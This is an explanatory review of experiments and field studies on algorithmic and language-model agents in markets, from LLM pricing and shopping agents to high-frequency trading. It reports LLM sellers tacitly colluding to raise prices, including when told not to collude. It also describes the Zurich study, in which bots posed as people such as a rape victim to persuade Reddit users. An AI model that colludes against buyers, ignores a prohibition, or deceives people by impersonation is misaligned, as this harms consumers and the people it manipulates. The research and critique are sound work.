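Both GPT-4 agents used the same model, which real competitors may not. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested mixtures. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. These are some of the results over the last 50 periods:

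| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

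The GPT sellers' prices usually rose so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, so the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. On average, buyers in that market were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

The other differences come largely from the opening periods. Gemini sellers always started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models nearly stopped responding. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Prices stayed at the level they had reached, with little retaliation to sustain them.

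A market can therefore change a great deal when some of its sellers switch models. Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the profit gain from 24% to 73%. The remaining DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and made more profit, so the firm whose software raises prices may not be the one that benefits most. Markets with GPT sellers were much less likely to settle. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included them did, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

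With 20 runs per combination, most of the differences between mixed markets and their single-model counterparts could be due to chance after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The clearest exception is the market with one of each model, where profits were lower than the single-model average. The ranking of models will also become outdated quickly, and more capable models may behave differently.

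Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. A prohibition in the instructions didn't reduce collusion, but an external enforcement system did. Price records may not reveal whether sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* compares pairs of language-model sellers that charged twice their cost in nearly every period. Some would have punished a price cut and others wouldn't, but their prices and profits looked the same until the researchers intervened.

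### Language models as buyers

When agents do the shopping, the main risk to sellers is that many customers start making the same choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store for their 2025 paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and had agents based on several companies' models shop in it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings and labels to measure how much each affected the agents' choices.

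The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. A model update could drastically change which products they favoured. A product's position on the page strongly affected their choices, but the best position differed between models. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to prefer those the platform endorsed. A seller could also win a significantly larger market share by using another AI agent to make small changes to its product description.

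Suppose agents place 40% of all orders for kettles. One kettle gets 70% of the agents' orders and 10% of the orders people place themselves, so its market share is 34%. If a model update cuts its share of the agents' orders to 10%, its market share falls to 10%, even though its price, quality and popularity with people haven't changed. Quirks partly cancel out when people choose for themselves, but not when thousands of copies of one model share them. The size of the effect in a real shop would depend on the share of orders placed by agents, how many different models are in use and how much each agent knows about its user.

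Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, has agents that negotiate for sellers, which the mock shop lacked. Customers' agents look for services such as restaurant meals and home repairs, exchange messages with businesses' agents, compare offers and pay. The experiments included markets with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The best models came close to the maximum benefit for customers only when the search tool returned ideal results, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. Lucier and colleagues found a benefit from making offers easier to check, but an agent that accepts the first offer gets little of it. Businesses would have a reason to spend money on replying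 faster, as trading firms do, even though no exchange rule gives priority to the earliest offer.

### Language models as workers

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar simulated a gig economy in *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, released in December 2025. Language-model agents competed for jobs, developed skills and built reputations. As on real freelance platforms, clients couldn't be sure how good a worker was before hiring, or how much effort the worker put in afterwards. Agents told to assess their own abilities, study their rivals and plan ahead adapted better when conditions changed. Pay fell across the market, and a few agents quickly came to dominate it.

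Reputation is one reason to expect this. Suppose a job costs a worker $20 to do, but a good review is worth $15 in later profit. The worker gains by taking the job for anything over $5. Newcomers therefore bid low, and those who win early jobs gain reviews that help them win more. A popular human freelancer eventually runs out of hours and turns work away. Software can take many jobs at once, so a real platform's limit on how many jobs each agent may hold could matter as much as the agents' skill.

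The workers who lost out in this simulation were also agents, which don't need to earn a living and can't change careers. Human freelancers facing the same bids might lower their prices, move to work that agents do badly, or leave the platform. A simulation with only agents can't show which they would choose.

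## Experiments that mix people and algorithms

People who meet algorithmic agents in a market can copy them, undercut them, refuse to use them or leave. Researchers can observe some of these choices by putting people and software in the same artificial market and paying the people according to their results. If the researchers also randomly assign different software or information to people, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the software or information caused it, at least under the conditions of the experiment.

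### Software traders against people

In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001) at IBM put people and trading software into the same market for the first time. The market worked much like a stock exchange's order book. Every trader had a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept, and earned the difference between that limit and the price agreed. If a buyer with a limit of $1.50 pays $1.00 to a seller with a limit of $0.20, the buyer earns $0.50 and the seller earns $0.80.

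Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, describes the six sessions IBM ran, each with equal numbers of people and programs. To give the people a chance to compete, the researchers made the programs sleep between actions. The fast programs slept about a second and woke early whenever anyone posted a price or traded. The slow ones, used in one session, slept about five seconds and woke early only for a trade.

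The programs earned more than the people in all six sessions. On average they made 10,381 units of profit, 41% more than the people's 7,358. The programs made 102.6% of the profit they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, and the people made 87.6% of theirs.

These averages imply that the people fell short of their benchmark by about 1,040 units, while the programs beat theirs by about 260. Most of what the people lost therefore disappeared instead of going to the programs, because some worthwhile trades never happened or the wrong traders made them. Das and colleagues hadn't expected this, since markets with only people or only programs had been almost perfectly efficient in earlier experiments. Prices in the mixed market also stayed far from equilibrium.

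Marco De Luca and Dave Cliff published the first replication in 2011, ten years after IBM's experiment. Software again beat people, and newer trading programs did better than the ones IBM had used. But in both experiments, all participants received their buying and selling instructions at the same moment, which favors fast programs. Foresight reports further sessions in which instructions arrived gradually, as a broker's orders do, and the software was no longer clearly superior.

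Telling people about the software can also change the outcome. Foresight describes an experiment by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt, who ran six sessions with only people, six with programs that people didn't know about, and six with programs they did know about. Compared with the human-only sessions, the market captured more of the possible gains from trade when people knew about the programs and less when they didn't. Six sessions of each kind is a small sample, especially since Grossklags and Schmidt warned that results varied a great deal between sessions.

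In *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) changed the speed of the programs. Faster programs could make the market less efficient, and they traded more with one another and less with people. This split matters to a human trader who depends on finding someone to trade with, but the average profit of each group would not reveal it.

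### A colluding algorithm that people could refuse

Pricing experiments let people choose whether to use the software, a choice the IBM traders didn't have. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave 200 people a pricing algorithm that was very good at colluding and let them decide whether to use it. Another 100 people set their own prices without it.

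Each market had two sellers with no costs. They chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices were equal. No customer would pay more than 4. A game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted about 20 rounds on average. Everyone played five games, and new partners were drawn before each.

The researchers had trained the algorithm beforehand by Q-learning. It starts by charging 4 and stays there as long as the rival does. If the rival charges anything else, it drops to 1, and it returns to 4 only after both sellers have charged 1 in the same round. Two copies of it therefore charge 4, the monopoly price, forever. All participants practised against it, and those who could adopt it also saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

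Half of the 200 participants had to let the algorithm set their prices for a whole game if they adopted it. The other half, if they adopted it, received the algorithm's price as a recommendation, which they could override in any round. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86%, depending on the game and the group. It averaged 53% among those who had to give up control and 82% among those who could override, and it fell over time in both groups.

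The average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices, moved in a direction that the researchers had not predicted:

| | People only | Full delegation | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Fully delegating pricing to the algorithm raised prices at first. But by the fifth game, people without the algorithm had learned to keep prices high among themselves, and they charged more than both groups with access to it.

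Under full delegation, the trouble came from people who chose not to delegate. A person competing with the algorithm could charge 3 while it charged 4, take the whole market, and earn a profit of 180. The algorithm dropped its price to 1 in the next round. If the person also charged 1, each earned 30 and the algorithm returned to 4, so the person could undercut it again. People did this in 44 of the 127 markets that paired a person with the algorithm.

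The cycle brings in an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from matching the algorithm at 4, but it cuts the income of the seller using the algorithm from 120 to 15. The practice rounds and instructions had made the algorithm's behaviour plain, so Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own profit. The sellers they undercut had reason to regret adopting the algorithm, even though adopting it earned more on average whatever the other seller did.

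Recommendations failed for a different reason. After a price cut, the algorithm recommended that its user charge 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Users ignored that advice and charged more 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the game. They may have been trying to end the price war sooner, but each attempt delayed the round in which both sellers charged 1, so the algorithm kept recommending 1.

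That failure depends on the kind of advice. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 129 people play in groups of three, choosing how much to produce instead of what to charge. Each would produce 24.75 units in equilibrium, but 16.5 each would maximise their joint profit. Some groups received recommendations that the researchers had secretly lowered by 8.25 units, the full difference between those two quantities. Participants in these groups produced about 21.5 units each, roughly six fewer than people without advice, and earned more. They also earned more than people who received honest advice tailored to them, but that difference could be due to chance.

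This algorithm calculated a new recommendation every round from what the rivals had just done, so people who followed it only partly still moved towards higher prices. It had no punishment phase in which they could get stuck. It could also raise prices more, because groups of three rarely collude unless they can communicate. The pairs in the delegation experiment already colluded without help, so a colluding algorithm could hardly raise their prices much further.

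### Who writes the repricer's rules

In both of those experiments, people could respond to their rivals every round, whereas sellers who use a repricer choose a rule and leave it running. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* reproduced this with 483 pairs of people recruited online. Each person built a rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones, and the two rules then competed for 50 periods without either person intervening. Each pair played five games and could revise their rules between games after seeing the results. Prices could range from 2 to 10, and the lower price won each sale. Supply cost nothing, so the competitive price was 2, the lowest allowed.

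The version described earlier, with its warning about a race to the bottom and its ready-made matching rule, was one of six dashboards. All six allowed exactly the same rules. They differed only in the advice and shortcuts on the screen:

| Dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| No help | 3.43 |
| Chatbot giving neutral advice | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 |
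| Warning and a menu of three rules | 4.26 |
| Warning and one button for the matching rule | 5.28 |

A few sentences of text raised prices by a fifth. The single button raised them by more than half, although only 40% of the rules built on that dashboard were matching rules. A menu that offered the same matching rule beside two more aggressive ones raised prices much less, because many people picked the aggressive ones. The increases came from higher opening prices and from rules that were slower to undercut. Prices then changed little over the 50 periods.

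The neutral chatbot made no clear difference, though about three-quarters of the people given it used it. Newer models might produce a different result. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.3, from 2024, and when the researchers had language models build rules themselves, Llama's prices were lower than those of people with no help. Newer models with reasoning mode on mostly chose matching rules with high opening prices. In 15 pairings where both sellers were reasoning models, the average price was 5.20, about the same as people reached with the single button.

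Two sellers with the same dashboard might be coordinating on what they both see. To check this, the researchers ran everyone's rule from the first game on a computer against the rules of people who had received no help. Rules built with the single button still raised the price by 0.63, from 3.23. This is an example of interference, since a seller who has never seen the warning can end up in a market with higher prices because its rival has seen it.

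Regulators sometimes propose keeping a person in charge of pricing software as a safeguard. Human control did lower prices in the delegation experiment, because people undercut the algorithm and overrode it. People also had full control in the repricer experiment, in that they wrote every rule, but the dashboard raised prices by influencing their choices. They couldn't step in halfway through a game to take a sale from a rival. The safeguard seems to depend on when people can act and who has been advising them.

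### Stronger and weaker agents for hire

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what difference it makes when everyone has an agent but some people have better ones. The study used 69 of the company's employees and their own belongings. In December 2025 the company's language model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Agents based on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system. Each agent had a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun.

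Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees didn't know that the models varied or which run would count. The run that counted was one of the all-Opus runs. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

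In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each than people with a weaker Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction.

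The price estimates cover only completed deals, and agents don't find their deals at random. If Opus agents were also better at spotting keen buyers, the estimates overstate what they gained by haggling.

The people with weaker agents showed little sign of noticing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They also saw and ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

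With only 28 people, however, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus run for a standard test to rule out chance. The result is compatible with nobody noticing a difference or with a fair number of people noticing one. The fairness ratings have a simpler explanation, which is that $38 is not an obviously unfair price for a broken bicycle, and a seller with no second sale to compare it with has no reason to complain.

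Each extra dollar an Opus seller gains comes from the buyer. If everyone used the stronger model, most of the price advantage would cancel out, and any benefit would have to come from better matches between people and goods. Anthropic didn't run a market in which employees traded for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether even the stronger agents did better than their owners would have.

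### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

The best-known experiment on a social platform took place without the participants' knowledge. On Reddit's r/changemyview forum, members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post 1,783 comments there from accounts that appeared to belong to people. In different threads, the bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts so that the bot could tailor its argument to that person.

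In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the bots' comments won deltas three to six times as often as ordinary members' comments. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to follow the platform's rules. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, members were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers then decided not to publish.

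The setting is the draft's main strength. These were real arguments among people who didn't know they were being studied, and members already gave one another deltas. But the researchers randomised only which kind of bot comment a post received, not the comparison between bots and people. Many ordinary members write a quick line or arrive after the discussion has moved on, so a bot that always replies fully and promptly could beat the average member without being more persuasive than a person who did the same. A delta also records only what someone said in the thread, so it doesn't show what they believed a month later. Without a published paper, other researchers have had little chance to test any of this, and the multiple of three to six is therefore weak evidence about persuasion. The evidence that the bots operated for months without being exposed is much stronger.

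### Short games and small stakes

The result of the delegation experiment depended on how long it ran. Had the researchers stopped after one game, they would have reported that full delegation to a colluding algorithm raises prices, but after five games they reported the opposite. Neither result predicts what would happen over a year, when people might tire of undercutting or suppliers might sell an algorithm that copes with it better.

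Low stakes matter most where people act against their own interests. A participant who repeatedly undercut the algorithm earned 15 units a round less than by cooperating, or about €2 less over a typical game, and only one of the five games counted towards the payment. The undercutting cost the other seller about €15. Many people will give up €2 to win, but a firm that gave up an eighth of its profit to hurt a rival would have to explain this to its owners. This kind of undercutting is therefore probably less common among real sellers, and collusion easier. Higher pay would not necessarily help people who are slow to spot a good trade, as those in IBM's market were.

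The participants also could not leave the market. A trader who kept losing to IBM's programs stayed until the session ended, and a seller with a bad rule played another game. In a real market, they might leave, and high prices might attract newcomers who undercut the remaining sellers. The experiments therefore give better evidence about how people respond to an agent than about how many of them will still be in the market a year later or what buyers will pay then.

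## Field data from stock exchanges: the arrival of high-frequency traders

Laboratory markets last a few hours, but stock exchanges have years of records on what happened when high-frequency traders (HFTs) joined the people and firms already trading. High-frequency trading began growing rapidly in the mid-2000s. According to Breckenfelder, it accounted for more than 60% of US share trading at its peak in 2009 and about half by 2017. HFTs started trading different stocks at different times, so researchers can compare stocks that had just gained an HFT with stocks that hadn't. Most of these studies measure liquidity, which is how easily people can trade a stock without paying much or moving its price.

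### Automated quotes in New York

Until 2003, the dealer assigned to each stock on the New York Stock Exchange, called a specialist, published its best bid and ask by hand. Early that year the exchange began to replace these quotes with software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Trading algorithms then got faster feedback and sent more orders and cancellations. Because the exchange introduced the software a few stocks at a time, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) could use the timing as an instrumental variable for algorithmic trading.

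"Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?" found that algorithmic trading narrowed bid-ask spreads and reduced adverse selection, especially for large stocks. News also reached prices more through changes in quotes and less through trades. Dealers who use algorithms to update outdated quotes before anyone can trade against those quotes would produce this pattern. If the main effect had been more sniping of outdated quotes, adverse selection should have risen.

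The estimate is valid only if automated quotes affected trading costs through algorithms alone. But people could see the new quotes too, so some of the benefit may have come from people knowing the current best price rather than from algorithms. The study also covers every kind of algorithmic trading, including programs that split an investor's large order into small pieces to avoid moving the price. It is therefore strong evidence that automation helped in 2003, but weaker evidence about HFTs.

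### One firm and a new European exchange

Menkveld's *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* (2013) studies a single high-frequency trader that traded Dutch shares on both Euronext, the established exchange, and Chi-X, a new rival with lower fees. The trader's arrival coincided with rapid growth at Chi-X and a 50% fall in the bid-ask spread.

In 80% of its trades, the firm had posted the quote and someone else accepted it. It made an average of 1,397 trades a day in each stock, with a gross profit of €0.88 per trade, or about €1,230 per stock per day. In Menkveld's breakdown, the firm earned €1.55 a trade from the spread after fees and lost €0.68 because prices moved while it was holding shares. That loss combined a gain of €0.45 on positions held for less than five seconds with a loss of €1.13 on those held for longer. The firm therefore made its money mainly from the spread,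 as older dealers had, and its speed helped it avoid holding shares for long. It also used Euronext to get rid of shares.

Menkveld concludes that Chi-X could not have succeeded without a trader of this kind. It is less clear how much of the 50% fall the firm caused, since a cheaper rival exchange might have lowered trading costs anyway. But competition between exchanges doesn't always lower them. *Trading in Fragmented Markets* estimates that, in a market with two exchanges, the spread would be 23% lower if there were only one. It attributes this to traders who exploit price differences between exchanges, imposing costs on dealers that outweigh the benefit of competition. If the same was true of Dutch shares, the HFT deserves more of the credit for the narrower spread.

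### Eleven entrants at a Canadian exchange

Studying the effects of competition among high-frequency traders requires more than one entrant. Brogaard and Garriott's *High-Frequency Trading Competition* uses records from Alpha, a Canadian exchange that opened in November 2008 and had no high-frequency traders for its first five months. By September 2012, eleven had arrived. Each started with some stocks and added others later, which produced 1,121 separate entries across 279 stocks.

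The records gave each firm a code instead of a name, so Brogaard and Garriott identified HFTs by their behaviour. A firm counted as an HFT if it held less than 15% of its daily volume overnight and switched between buying and selling in at least 40% of its trades for two weeks. They compared each stock that gained an HFT with a similar Alpha stock that had not gained one around the same time. They left out the first HFT to enter each stock to measure the effect of competition between HFTs.

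The effective spread and the realized spread are two measures of trading cost. Suppose someone buys a share at $20.04 when the midpoint between the best bid and ask is $20.00. The effective spread is twice the difference, or 8 cents, which is 40 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the midpoint. If the midpoint has risen to $20.03 five seconds later, the dealer who sold the share is only 1 cent ahead. The realized spread is twice that, or 2 cents, and approximates what dealers keep after the price has moved against them.

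These are the changes, in basis points, when an HFT that mainly posted quotes entered a stock. They cover only trades started by people and firms other than HFTs:

| Entrant | Effective spread, first month | Effective spread, third month | Realized spread, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second HFT | −38.4 | −34.5 | −26.6 |
| Third HFT | −4.5 | −4.5 | −5.2 |
| Fourth or later | −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 |

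The second entrant's effect was large and lasted. On a $20 share, 38.4 basis points is almost 8 cents. The third entrant's effect could be due to chance by the third month, and the changes after the fourth and later entries could also be due to chance.

About 70% of that first-month fall came from a drop in the realized spread, the part of the spread that dealers keep. The quantity model of competition predicts this drop, which the sniping models rule out.

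The entry of HFTs that mainly accepted other traders' quotes had no clear effect on spreads in the first month, and spreads fell slightly in some later months. According to those models, these HFTs should have done harm.

HFTs choose which stocks to enter, so they might have picked stocks whose spreads were about to fall anyway. Brogaard and Garriott tested this by trying to predict the entries. A stock's volume, spread and volatility explained between 24% and 41% of the variation in how many HFTs it attracted, but recent market conditions explained at most 4% of the variation in when they entered. This makes it less likely that the HFTs were reacting to a trend already under way.

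### Stockholm gets its first international HFTs

In *Competition between high-frequency traders, and market quality*, Breckenfelder studied the first international HFTs to enter the Swedish market, in 2009, and found the opposite. The data cover the 30 stocks in Stockholm's main index from June 2009 to January 2010 and identify the firms behind each trade. Nearly all trading in these stocks took place on one exchange, so Breckenfelder could see how many HFTs were active in each stock on any day.

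The main comparison is between stocks with one active HFT and stocks with two or more. It uses 228 periods in which a stock switched from one state to the other, each covering up to three days before and after the switch. Breckenfelder found these changes when HFTs competed:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread | up 5%, or about 1 basis point |
| Price movement caused by trades | up 18% or 23%, depending on the measure |
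| Share of other traders' orders that the market couldn't fill completely | up 4 percentage points |
| Volatility within the day | up 9% to 14% |
| Volatility from one day to the next | no clear change |

The share of HFTs' trading that Breckenfelder classed as speculative also rose, from 29% to 41%. By one test, a purchase was speculative if the price had risen over the previous five minutes and then fell back over the next five, and a sale was speculative if the reverse happened. Competing HFTs traded in the same direction in about 70% of five-minute periods.

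If a second HFT enters a stock when it is volatile and leaves when it calms down, a six-day window will show higher volatility under competition even if the HFT has no effect. Breckenfelder found that exits reversed the effects of entries, but the same reversal would appear if HFTs were only reacting to volatility.

A rule change in October 2009 provides a better test. European exchanges reduced the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move, for some stocks and not for others, depending on the share price. Breckenfelder (2020), in *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?*, used this to separate an increase in HFT trading from an increase in the number of HFTs:

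| Stocks | HFT share of trading | New HFTs | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick size unchanged | No change | No | Comparison group |
| Tick size cut, but still within the earlier range relative to price | From 8% to 16% | No | Same or better |
| Tick size cut below the earlier range relative to price | From 8% to about 24% | Yes | Worse |

The arrival of rival HFTs did harm, but more trading by those already present did not. The evidence is weaker because the stocks that attracted new HFTs also ended up with the smallest ticks relative to their prices. A very small tick lets a trader jump ahead of a waiting order by improving the price trivially, which can discourage people from posting large orders. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the tick size, and with 30 stocks split three ways it is hard to tell. Breckenfelder still drew the same conclusion in the version published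 in a journal in 2024.

### Why the two countries disagree

Speculative trading explains some of the conflict. Swedish HFTs speculated more when they had rivals. In Canada, later entrants also relied more on accepting other traders' quotes. HFTs that entered a stock with no other HFT posted the quote in 70% of their trades, compared with 30% for those that entered a stock with six or more. But the entrants that mainly accepted quotes didn't widen spreads on Alpha, so speculation alone can't explain the conflict. The two studies also classify trades differently. An HFT that buys at someone's quote just before the price rises permanently is aggressive by the Canadian definition but not speculative by the main Swedish one, because the price doesn't fall back.

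The number of high-frequency traders entering a market is only a limited guide to their effect, because the studies disagree about what happens when the number rises from one to two. This step brought the largest improvement in Canada but made liquidity worse in Sweden.

The choice of measures doesn't explain the conflict either. Breckenfelder used several that Brogaard and Garriott did not, but both studies looked at bid-ask spreads and got opposite results. The time span may matter more, since a second dealer might take weeks to put pressure on the first. The Canadian study followed stocks for three months after an entry, while the main Swedish comparison covered three days at most.

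The biggest difference is probably the state of the market before the HFTs arrived. The Swedish stocks had average spreads of only 9 to 24 basis points, so the second entrant's effect on Alpha was larger than the whole spread in Stockholm. A new dealer had far more excess profit to compete away on Alpha. Even after a third HFT entered a stock on Alpha, the spread was about 175 basis points, compared with 100 for the same stocks on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Spreads on the two exchanges became similar only after a fourth HFT entered.

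Spreads were narrower in Toronto than on Alpha, so investors who could already trade at Toronto's prices gained less than the figures for Alpha suggest. Breckenfelder objects that Alpha handled only 7% to 18% of trading in Canadian stocks, and that its frequent computer upgrades could have affected the results. The second HFT to enter a stock on Alpha may also have been trading it in Toronto for years. Brogaard and Garriott measured the effects of competition between fast traders on a new exchange, rather than in a stock as Breckenfelder did.

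Both results could therefore be correct. HFTs helped most where few dealers were competing, and on Alpha those that entered after the third added little benefit. In stocks that were already cheap to trade, another HFT could improve little but could still pick off other traders' quotes. Menkveld and Zoican offer some support for this. They report that the effects of a speed upgrade at NASDAQ OMX, which runs the Stockholm exchange, fit their model, in which a faster exchange can widen spreads.

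### The measured cost of the speed race

These studies infer sniping from its effects on spreads. Observing it directly requires data on the traders who arrived too late, which ordinary order-book data leave out. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares using order-book data to seeing only the winner of a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the full record of messages to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

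"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports about one race a minute in each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. The winners were disproportionately traders accepting a quote, as the sniping model predicts.

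The average race was worth about half a tick. Spread over all trading, the profits came to 0.42 basis points, according to Finextra's summary, *BIS quantifying the HFT arms race*. That is 42p on a £10,000 trade, or £42,000 a year for a fund that trades £1 billion. The total in Britain was about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, but this assumes other exchanges resemble London.

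Races accounted for roughly a third of the effective spread in London, so most of the cost of trading there had other causes. In the simplest sniping model, races would account for the entire spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without these races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

The London figure is close to the Swedish one. When HFTs competed in Stockholm, the spread widened by about 1 basis point. A trader pays half the spread on each trade, so the extra cost was about half a basis point. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the two studies used different methods in different markets. Still, both suggest that sniping does a small amount of harm per trade in large, heavily traded stocks.

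The London estimate compares today's market with a hypothetical one that still has fast dealers but no races, so it doesn't show that investors would pay less if HFTs disappeared. The New York and Chi-X studies compare markets before and after automation, and they found that costs fell.

### Dealers, investors and researchers

The older dealers were the clearest losers. The review *What do we know about high frequency trading* concludes that HFTs have largely replaced them, often using the same business model at lower cost. It also finds that most research up to that point linked HFTs to better liquidity and cheaper trading.

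Some of the older dealers were obliged to buy when others were selling, but the high-frequency traders did not take on this obligation. *Electronic trading and market structure*, a review for the British government, reports that trading costs generally fell but became more erratic as markets became electronic, with the 2010 flash crash as an extreme example. An average spread is a poor guide to the cost of selling on the worst day of the year, when a dealer's obligation to buy would have been most valuable.

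New HFTs also took trading volume from established ones, according to an earlier version of the Canadian study with a smaller sample, and established HFTs that posted quotes had to tighten them. Their revenue appeared to fall, though this could be due to chance, and it remained positive for the average firm. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* also notes that HFTs kept entering a stock even after a third HFT had entered, when they were mostly taking business from one another.

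The effect on investors depends on how much they trade at once. Someone buying a few shares pays roughly half the spread, so the extra cost in Sweden was about 5 kronor on a 100,000-kronor purchase. A pension fund buying a large block also pays for moving the price, and the measures of that cost worsened by 18% and 23%. The fund was also more likely to find too few shares on offer to complete its order. Studies that report only the spread don't measure most of these effects.

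Better liquidity can also coincide with losses for small investors. In 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions held every few seconds to continuous trading, which rewards speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises a study of the change by Lee and colleagues. Liquidity improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, and their shares earned unusually high returns. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more than before, which spreads alone would not show.

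People who research companies may also have lost. Baldauf and Mollner's model predicts that these researchers will produce less information when fast traders leave them less time to profit from it.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, studied 54,879 stock-quarters (one stock observed for one quarter) of US data, using a new measure of how much information prices contain before a company's scheduled announcements. Prices contained 9% to 13% less information when algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, and the effect appeared up to a month before an announcement. As a rough illustration, if a company's results will eventually move its share price by $10, and $5 of that move would normally happen before the announcement, about $4.45 would happen beforehand with the higher level of algorithmic trading.

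This is consistent with the New York finding that algorithms made quotes more informative, because algorithms can put existing news into prices faster while giving people less reason to look for new information. A trader who needs a fair price this afternoon benefits from the speed, while a company's owners or lenders may care more about whether anyone has researched its prospects.

Weller's result is only as reliable as its measure of algorithmic trading, since public data don't show which orders come from algorithms. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) uses the four usual proxies: the share of trades in unusually small lots, the ratio of trades to orders, the ratio of cancellations to trades, and the average trade size. These proxies capture both HFTs and programs that split an investor's large order, so the loss of information can't be attributed to HFTs alone.

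### When the people left the floor

The NYSE kept some human traders long after other US exchanges had gone fully electronic. On 23 March 2020 it closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. The closure reversed the usual natural experiment by removing the remaining human traders from a market that algorithms already dominated.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared stocks that lost their floor traders with stocks that never had any. After the floor closed, spreads widened and prices strayed further from their underlying value. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that these pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, and describes the comparison group as similar stocks on the fully electronic Nasdaq. The floor then reopened in two partial stages with different rules. Brogaard and colleagues conclude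 from the differences between the stages that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

The floor closed in the middle of a market panic. If the pandemic hit companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange harder than similar companies on Nasdaq, their spreads would have widened more even if the floor had stayed open. The staged reopening makes this explanation less likely, because the panic didn't follow the exchange's reopening schedule.

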